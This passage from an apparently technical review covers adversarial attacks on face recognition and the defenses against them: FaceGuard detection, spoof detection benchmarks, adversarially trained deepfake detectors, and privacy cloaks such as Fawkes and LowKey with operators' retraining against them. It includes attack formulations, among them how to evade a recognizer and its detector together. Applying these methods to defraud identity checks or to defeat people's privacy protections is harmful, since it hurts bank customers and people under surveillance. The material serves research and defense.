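5. The generator learns to make changes that are small and realistic but lower the similarity cos(F(x), F(x + G(x, z))), where F is the embedding from FaceNet.

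The generator also has to produce different changes for different random numbers. Its training therefore rewards a high value of:

‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖₁ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Without this reward, the generator could ignore z and make the same change to a photograph every time, and the detector could overfit to a few patterns.

Once deployed, the system sends images with a detector score below a threshold straight to the recognizer and sends the rest through the purifier first. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that purifying only the flagged images avoids the false rejections caused by purifying real ones.

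Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on 9,164 real photographs from LFW and six attacked versions of each. FaceGuard had not trained on any of the six attacks, but it missed 46 of the 54,984 attacked images and wrongly flagged 28 real ones. Of the 46 misses, 44 came from an attack that warps the shape of the face. FaceGuard's average accuracy was 99.81%, compared with 97.12% for a detector trained on the six attacks themselves. Its accuracy was 98.23% when its generator had no reward for variety.

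Deb and colleagues also compared FaceGuard with adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The attacked column gives the average across the six attacks.

| Defense | Real photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82 | 34.27 |
| Adversarial training | 96.42 | 11.23 |
| Adversarial training with a learned attack generator (L2L) | 96.89 | 16.76 |
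| Purifier without a detector (NRP) | 97.54 | 61.44 |
| FaceGuard | 99.81 | 77.46 |

FaceGuard has an advantage on real photographs because almost all of them reach an unchanged recognizer. The poor results for adversarial training are harder to explain. ArcFace did worse under attack with adversarial training than with no defense, whereas the adversarially trained models in RobFR withstood much larger changes than undefended models did. One possible reason is that Deb and colleagues used the public code from *Fast is better than free*, which trains on a one-step attack. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against many-step methods such as MTER.

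FaceGuard flagged nearly every attacked image, but ArcFace still failed to match 22.5% of the attacked pairs after purification.

### False alarms among legitimate users

FaceGuard wrongly flagged 0.31% of real photographs, which sounds negligible. But attacks are usually rare, so false alarms can greatly outnumber correct ones. Suppose a bank receives a million login photographs a day and 100 of them are attacks. At the error rates measured on LFW, the detector would produce:

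false alarms: 999,900 × 28/9,164 ≈ 3,055

correct alarms: 100 × 54,938/54,984 ≈ 100

share of alarms that are attacks: 100/3,155 ≈ 3.2%

About 97 of every 100 flagged photographs would come from legitimate users. If the bank rejected every flagged photograph, it would turn away about 3,000 customers a day to stop 100 attackers. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. A better option is to respond to an alarm less drastically, such as by purifying the image or asking for a second photograph.

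Beauty filters would make the problem worse. If one customer in ten used a filter and the detector flagged every edited image, the bank would get another 100,000 alarms a day. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because these images really are edited. The developer would have to train the detector to distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones, which is harder because an attacker can use the same kinds of edit.

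### Printed photographs, replays and masks

Detectors of physical spoofs usually learn from recordings of live faces and known spoofs. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them look for fine traces such as distorted colors, inconsistent edges, the moiré patterns that screens produce, and marks left from casting a mask. Some developers give the network an additional task, such as estimating depth, since a printed photograph lacks the depth of a real face. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these detectors do well on the dataset they trained on but get worse when recording conditions change.

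A new type of spoof may leave none of the traces that a detector has learned. To test for this, *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019) introduced SiW-M, a collection of 968 videos covering 13 types of spoof. Researchers train a detector on 12 types and 80% of the videos of live faces, test it on the remaining type and the other live videos, and repeat this for each type.

Results can vary greatly between attack types. *Physics-Guided Spoof Trace Disentanglement for Generic Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) trained its detector without examples of makeup worn to hide identity, and the detector then labeled every such example as live. *S-Adapter* (2023) later reported an average error more than five points below the previous best on this test, but an average over all 13 types can hide complete failure on one of them.

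Another approach is to train the detector only on images of real faces. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) does this, then tests each type of spoof separately, using a different dataset. Such a detector can't overfit to known spoofs, but it may mistake an unusual camera or lighting for an attack.

### One detector for physical and digital attacks

A bank that checks selfies may face printed photographs, face swaps and adversarial noise, so researchers have tried to catch them all with one detector. *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2021) describes an early example, UniFAD, which was trained on 25 types of attack. It caught 94.73% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.2% of real faces. *MS-MFAD* (2026) describes joint detection, including the detection of attacks that combine physical and digital methods, as a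 prominent research topic.

Liu and colleagues ran the most informative recent test. Their dataset has 697,347 videos of 2,875 people and covers 14 physical and 40 digital attacks. The error rates in the table average the percentage of real faces rejected and the percentage of attacks accepted, so random guessing would score about 50. HiPTune is Liu and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | Known attacks, new people | New attack methods | New attack types |
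|---|---|---|---|
| HiPTune | 7.31 | 14.26 | 25.68 |
| CDCN++ | 12.77 | 15.23 | 37.55 |
| FA³-CLIP | 8.26 | 35.81 | 44.44 |

"New methods" means, for example, that the detectors trained on some face-swapping programs and were tested on others. For "new types", they trained on digital edits, adversarial noise and flat spoofs such as prints and screens, and were tested on three-dimensional masks and faces from diffusion models. Even HiPTune's average error more than tripled, to 25.68%, which is far too high for a bank. If both of its error rates were at that level, it would reject about one legitimate customer in four.

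Performance on known attacks was a poor guide to performance on new ones. FA³-CLIP was about one point behind HiPTune on known attacks but 19 to 22 points behind on new ones. Liu and colleagues report that the ranking of two detectors reversed on an older dataset from *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024), in tests that hold out either all physical or all digital attacks. A specialized detector had an error of 0.52% on known attacks, compared with 1.02% for CLIP, a general network trained on images and text. On held-out attacks, the specialized detector's error was 22.42% and CLIP's was 15.27%.

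Physical and digital attacks leave different traces, and Guo and colleagues argue that training on both can pull a network in conflicting directions. Their detector therefore adapts to each kind separately, but it isn't clearly better than an earlier detector. On a subset of the data from Liu and colleagues, its average error was 28.09%, slightly below the earlier detector's 29.60%. At the threshold where a detector misses attacks and rejects real faces at equal rates, however, its error was 34.00%, against 29.60% for the earlier detector.

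Developers can also simulate the traces that attacks leave. *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) adds artificial signs of physical and digital attacks to the training images. This method won a competition that drew 133 teams, according to *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024). For the next edition, Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues trained a detector on matched pairs of genuine and attack selfies and reached an average error of 2.10% (*Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, 2025). This figure isn't comparable with HiPTune's error on new attack types, because the two come from different tests.

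### When the attacker knows about the detector

A detector is usually a neural network too, so an attacker who has its weights can calculate how each pixel affects its score. To dodge recognition without raising an alarm, he combines both goals:

minimize over δ: cos( E(x + δ), E(r) ) + c · D(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the recognizer's embedding, r is his photograph on file, and D is the detector's score, which is high for suspicious images. The factor c is the weight he gives to avoiding detection.

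The three-pixel system from earlier shows how little this can hinder the attacker. Its match score has weights (3, −1, 0.5), and the attacker has to lower that score by more than 0.40. Suppose a detector has weights (−1, 1, −4) and raises an alarm when its score rises by more than 0.30.

| Change to the three pixels | Change in match score | Change in detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | −0.45 | +0.60 | Dodges the match but raises an alarm |
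| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.02) | −0.41 | +0.28 | Dodges the match without an alarm |

The third pixel contributes little to the match score but a lot to the detector's score, so the attacker hardly changes it. The detector still limits the attacker's options, and some attacks will fail because no change within the budget fools both the face recognition model and the detector.

The FaceGuard results don't measure performance against this kind of attacker, because the test images targeted ArcFace alone. During training, the generator also learns to fool only FaceNet and a separate realism check, not the detector. When Deb and colleagues trained the generator to fool the detector as well, the resulting detector scored 50.00% on a test with real faces and one of the six attacks. This wasn't a test of the finished system, but it does show that FaceGuard's training depends on the generator not being trained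 to fool the detector.

Attackers can sometimes fool a spoof detector without access to its weights. When researchers filmed printed photographs and replays for the SiW-M dataset, they ran an existing detector and recorded the moments when it labeled the spoof as live. An attacker who owns the same model of phone as the victim could use similar trial and error.

### Adversarial training for deepfake detectors

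Developers can apply adversarial training to the detector itself. In January 2026, Serrano and colleagues did this with five deepfake detectors, which they trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset with four kinds of manipulation. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA. FPBA was designed for deepfake detectors and changes both pixels and frequency patterns. All three attacks could change each color value by up to nine levels.

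The benchmark compares ordinary training with 11 kinds of adversarial training in 1,920 evaluations. It varies whether the attacker builds the altered images on the defender's architecture or a different one, and whether the images come from FaceForensics++ or from Celeb-DF-V2, a dataset that uses a face-swapping method the detectors had not trained on.

The table shows average attack success in percent. "Own model" means the training attacks came from the architecture being trained, and "several models" means they also came from other architectures.

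| Training attacks | Familiar data, same model | Familiar data, other model | New data, same model | New data, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, own model | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, several models | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FPBA, own model | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three, own model | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, several models | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

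On familiar data, adversarial training helped a great deal. Using attacks from several models was especially useful when the attacker's architecture differed from the defender's. On new data, most of the gain disappeared, and several methods made the detectors slightly easier to fool. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfit to the particular patterns in their training attacks. (They also report a mitigation rate, but it sometimes shows an improvement where attack success rose.)

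The attack success rates on new data include ordinary mistakes, because the benchmark counts every attacked image that the detector gets wrong. On clean images, the undefended detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF-V2 than on FaceForensics++. They rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image 79.8% of the time on Celeb-DF-V2, compared with 95.4% on FaceForensics++. Adversarial training raised the Celeb-DF-V2 figure to between 81.7% and 82.9% and changed the FaceForensics++ figure by at most about one point, so the extra failures on attacked images don't come from a loss of clean accuracy.

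Protection against an attack left out of training also depended on where the images came from. Training on FGSM and PGD lowered the success rate of the held-out attack, FPBA, against the same architecture from 85.8% to 35.7% on familiar data, but raised it from 45.5% to 64.1% on new data.

Detectors trained on PGD resisted PGD almost perfectly on familiar data, but FGSM, a weaker attack, still fooled them about 31% of the time within the same perturbation budget. A likely reason is that the detectors learned to recognize the fixed patterns of the ready-made training attacks without becoming stable under other changes of the same size.

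The 1.1% success rate also doesn't measure how often an attacker who knows the defense would succeed, because Serrano and colleagues built all their test attacks on detectors with ordinary training. Even the "same model" columns therefore describe a gray-box attacker. The researchers didn't run an attack directly against an adversarially trained detector in any of the 1,920 evaluations.

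## Training against photo cloaks that protect privacy

Some people try to fool face recognition to hide from the system's operator. A user may not want a social network to tag her at a demonstration, or a stranger to learn her name from a snapshot. Before posting a photograph, she can add a cloak, a change that misleads a recognizer but that her friends should barely notice. An operator who trains the recognizer on cloaked photographs removes this protection, using much the same methods that stop a thief from fooling the system.

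Cloaks differ in which photographs they alter. *Face-Off* alters the picture that a finished system is given to identify, such as a party photograph the user uploads. Fawkes and LowKey, two publicly available tools, alter the labeled pictures that an operator collects in advance, so that the system later fails on pictures the user can't alter, such as street camera footage.

### Face-Off

The *Face-Off* program finds the face in a photograph and uses PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack to move its embedding away from the user's other photographs or toward another person's. Commercial services keep their models secret, so the program computes the change δ on a substitute model and multiplies it by a factor α:

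x′ = x + α · δ

A larger α makes the cloak more likely to work on an unknown model, but also easier to see.

In August 2018, the *Face-Off* team altered photographs of the actor Matt Damon so that a recognizer would take him for Leonardo DiCaprio, then sent them to Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Face++. Once the change was large enough, each service's confidence that the pictures showed Damon fell below the threshold for a match. Face++ withstood changes nearly three times as large as Rekognition did. The same images still worked to varying degrees in August 2020, and the team concluded that the services had added no defense. But a test with one pair of actors can't show how often such cloaks work for other people.

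The cloaks did worse in a test with six celebrities. With α at 1.8, the services still listed the right person among their top three answers 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 8% to 58% with α at 5. When the team asked people about altered portraits with α between 1.4 and 2.4, only 40% were willing to upload at least one. The celebrity test and the survey didn't use identical cloaks, but their results suggest that many cloaks faint enough for users to accept are too weak to protect them.

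The team also tried adversarial training. They trained a FaceNet network on 23,435 photographs of 50 people, with equal numbers of cloaked and ordinary examples. The table shows how often it identified the right person, in percent.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, unaltered | 52.57 | 38.00 |
| MS-Celeb-1M, unaltered | 82.29 | 80.41 |
| VGGFace2, unaltered | 60.13 | 48.22 |
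| VGGFace2, cloaked | 41.49 | 48.59 |

Before adversarial training, a cloak lowered accuracy on VGGFace2 by about 19 points. Training eliminated this gap, but mostly by making the network worse: accuracy on cloaked faces rose by only 7 points, while accuracy on uncloaked faces fell by 12.

*Face-Off* treats this loss as a deterrent, since an operator would have to make the service worse for all users to identify the few who cloak their photos. The deterrent may be weaker than the paper's figures suggest. Its network was already poor before adversarial training, judging only 79.9% of LFW pairs correctly, while the substitute models used to make the cloaks reached 98% to 99.7%. MTER, which starts from a well-trained network, lost almost no accuracy on LFW.

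### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, pair each photograph x of the user with a photograph t of someone who looks very different to a recognizer. With E for the embedding, the program then searches for a cloak δ:

minimize over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖, subject to a limit on how visible δ is

A recognizer trained on these photographs associates the user's name with the wrong features. Shan and colleagues report protection rates above 95%, and 100% in tests on the three services that *Face-Off* also used.

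Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that large recognition systems seldom train on each person they identify. These systems usually use an already trained network to compute and store embeddings of labeled reference photographs. LowKey therefore aims to corrupt the stored embeddings rather than change the network's weights. It alters each photograph to move its embedding away from the original in four networks at once, both with and without blur, so that the cloak still works on unknown models and after filtering.

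Suppose Anna's real face has an embedding at 0 degrees, and cloaks have moved all her stored photographs to 90. A street camera then takes a picture of her whose embedding is at 5 degrees. Her stored photographs are 85 degrees away from it, while a stored photograph of Maria, at 40 degrees, is 35 away, so the system identifies her as Maria. If a friend posts one uncloaked photograph of Anna, at 0 degrees, it becomes the nearest and the system identifies her as Anna.

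Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities. They cloaked the stored photographs of 100 people and asked Amazon's and Microsoft's services to identify those people in new, unaltered photographs. For the Amazon test, they also stored a million photographs of other people. The table shows the percentage of times the services found the right person.

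| Service | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top answer | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
| Amazon, top 50 answers | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft, top answer | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its designers' own tests. Cherepanova and colleagues report that those tests used only 50 stored images for the commercial services. A police force that looks through 50 candidates would have found nearly every Fawkes user.

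Some cloaks target the training itself. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), changing the protected people's training photographs by up to eight color levels cut a network's accuracy on those people to 8%, half the accuracy that remained with an earlier method.

### The timing argument

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no cloak on stored photographs can protect people for long, because the operator always moves last:

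1. The user cloaks her photographs with the best tool available and posts them.
2. The operator copies the photographs and keeps them.
3. Later, the operator finds a recognizer that resists this cloak.
4. The operator applies the new recognizer to the old photographs and ignores any that the user has since posted with a better cloak.
5. The user's face has changed little, so the system recognizes her in new pictures.

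In the example with Anna, the new recognizer might place her cloaked photographs at 10 degrees instead of 90, although the files haven't changed. She can't recall or improve them. Her cloak has to withstand every recognizer that appears while she still looks similar, because the operator needs only one that works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system with photographs of someone at age 20 can reliably recognize that person at 30.

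An operator can reach step 3 by retraining or by waiting, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both on the FaceScrub dataset. In each of 20 trials, one person had cloaked all of their stored photographs and nobody else had. A system using an ordinary network called WebFace misidentified cloak users in 55% to 77% of new pictures and people without cloaks in 8%.

For the retraining test, the researchers ran the public cloaking tools on photographs of 265 people, then fine-tuned WebFace on the original and cloaked versions, labeled with the correct names. Fine-tuning took only 500 steps, with 32 photographs per step. Afterwards, the system misidentified other people who used cloaks no more often than it misidentified the average person. The defense also worked on a second set of photographs showing 150 celebrities.

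Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish training against cloaks from adversarial training in the strict sense, which needs fresh attacks because the attacker can respond to the model. The cloak on an old photograph can't change, which makes the operator's task much easier. Deepfake detectors trained on ready-made attacks often failed against attacks they hadn't seen, but that weakness matters little for photographs the operator already has.

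An operator who simply waits for newer networks doesn't need to know that cloaks exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues first tested the effect of waiting on object photographs from ImageNet. They altered the photographs by up to 16 color levels until four networks from 2015 never had the right label among their top five answers. A network published in December 2015 included the right label in its top five 36% of the time, and one from 2020 did so 86% of the time, although neither had been trained to resist attacks.

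Their evidence for waiting is less clear for faces. Fawkes 1.0, an updated version, always fooled the network it targeted but failed against two others, the recognizer MagFace and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the fine-tuned CLIP, which misidentified LowKey users in 16% of pictures, about twice its ordinary error rate. But MagFace and the original CLIP were public before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. So a cloak may fail on an unfamiliar kind of network, whether or not that network is newer. The *Face-Off* images, which still fooled commercial services after two years, also suggest that waiting doesn't always work quickly.

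The retraining result doesn't depend on future progress, so it is the stronger support for the timing argument. The experiments simplify the operator's task, because the photographs were already cropped and aligned and only one person at a time used a cloak. But they also favor the user, because the system had to rank the right name first.

### What the cloak designers answer

Shan and colleagues, who designed Fawkes, had already addressed some of these points before Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published their critique. They argued that the cloaks are hard to detect and remove because each photograph gets a different pattern, and reported that the cloaks withstood a range of countermeasures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later found evidence against the claim about detection. They trained a detector on photographs of 25 people and tested it on 20 others, where it caught 99.8% of the photographs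 with the strongest Fawkes cloaks. Almost none of its alarms were false, and a false alarm only makes the operator discard one usable photograph. Detection can also harm the user directly if the police take an interest in people who use cloaks.

How well a detector works, however, depends on which cloaking tool it was trained on. One trained only on LowKey caught 43.9% of Fawkes photographs, while one trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of LowKey photographs.

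Designers can also release better cloaks, as the Fawkes team did with version 1.0 in April 2021. This helps people posting their first photographs, but it helps those who already have photographs online much less. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave half of a user's photographs the original Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the network that version 1.0 had fooled every time made errors on only 6% of pictures. Uncloaked photographs cause the same problem, since an operator could use pictures from before the first cloaking tools appeared.

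*Face-Off* argues that making a model robust to cloaks reduces its accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues show how an operator can avoid that loss by keeping two networks. MagFace handles most pictures, and the robust network takes over only when MagFace isn't confident, which happens for fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combination was at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as MagFace alone, at 96.6%, and still resisted the cloaks. This seriously weakens the idea that operators won't train against cloaks for fear of losing accuracy.

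Shan and colleagues, who designed Fawkes, concede that it isn't future-proof, and Cherepanova and colleagues, who designed LowKey, concede that specially built systems may get around it. Shan and colleagues also advise users to remove name tags from group photographs and to use privacy laws to get uncloaked pictures taken down. A cloak that uses secret randomness for each user might make retraining harder, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing one an open problem and point out that an operator could still wait for a better recognizer.

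### Generated edits as cloaks

DiffPrivate, the 2025 attack that edits a face with a diffusion model, is also a privacy tool. Shapira and colleagues tested StyleAT and concluded that generated edits have a serious limitation as privacy protection, because hardened models still recognize the edited faces.

This conclusion is most convincing for photographs that users posted before the operator hardened the model. On LFW, DiffPrivate's strongest edits prevented most matches with the undefended RepVGG they were built for, but few with the hardened version. Part of that drop may come from the change of network rather than the hardening, but users lose protection either way, because operators do change networks.

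A user who could design her edits using the hardened model would be much better protected, but its operator is unlikely to share it. Edits this strong defeat much of the purpose of posting a photograph, since human volunteers often failed to recognize the person too.

### Whom the training protects

Banks and border agencies benefit from a recognizer that resists altered photographs, because it is harder for a fraudster to fool and can match a wanted man to his police record even if he has edited his picture. The same resistance removes one of the few ways that people watched by such systems can refuse recognition without the operator's consent. Training can't help one group without affecting the other, because the network learns only to identify the person in a picture, whatever that person's reason for altering it.

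Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that an unreliable cloak can be worse than none. Someone who would otherwise have kept her photos offline may post them because she trusts the tool, then lose her privacy when the operator retrains the face recognition model. They therefore look to legislation to restrict face recognition.

They see better prospects for a person who changes her appearance in front of the camera, for instance by wearing printed glasses. The operator has to commit to a model first, and she can then adapt her appearance to it. Her advantage may not last if the operator keeps the footage and analyzes it again with a later model.

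Adversarial training can also protect privacy when the recognizer is part of an anonymization system. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) studied a program that replaces each face in a video with a synthetic one while keeping its pose and expression. The program uses ArcFace to control the new identity, so an attacker who alters the video beforehand can mislead ArcFace and leave traces of the real person. Without an attack, six recognizers matched the replaced faces to the originals an average of 0.2% of the time, at a false accept rate of one in a thousand. Attacks built on CosFace raised this to 8.5%, and attacks on ArcFace raised it to 20.1%.

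To reduce the leak, Rosberg and colleagues trained a copy of ArcFace to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original network gives the clean image. They report that this training helps against visible distortions such as artificial snow and fog, while a simple filter that removes fine detail works against pixel noise.
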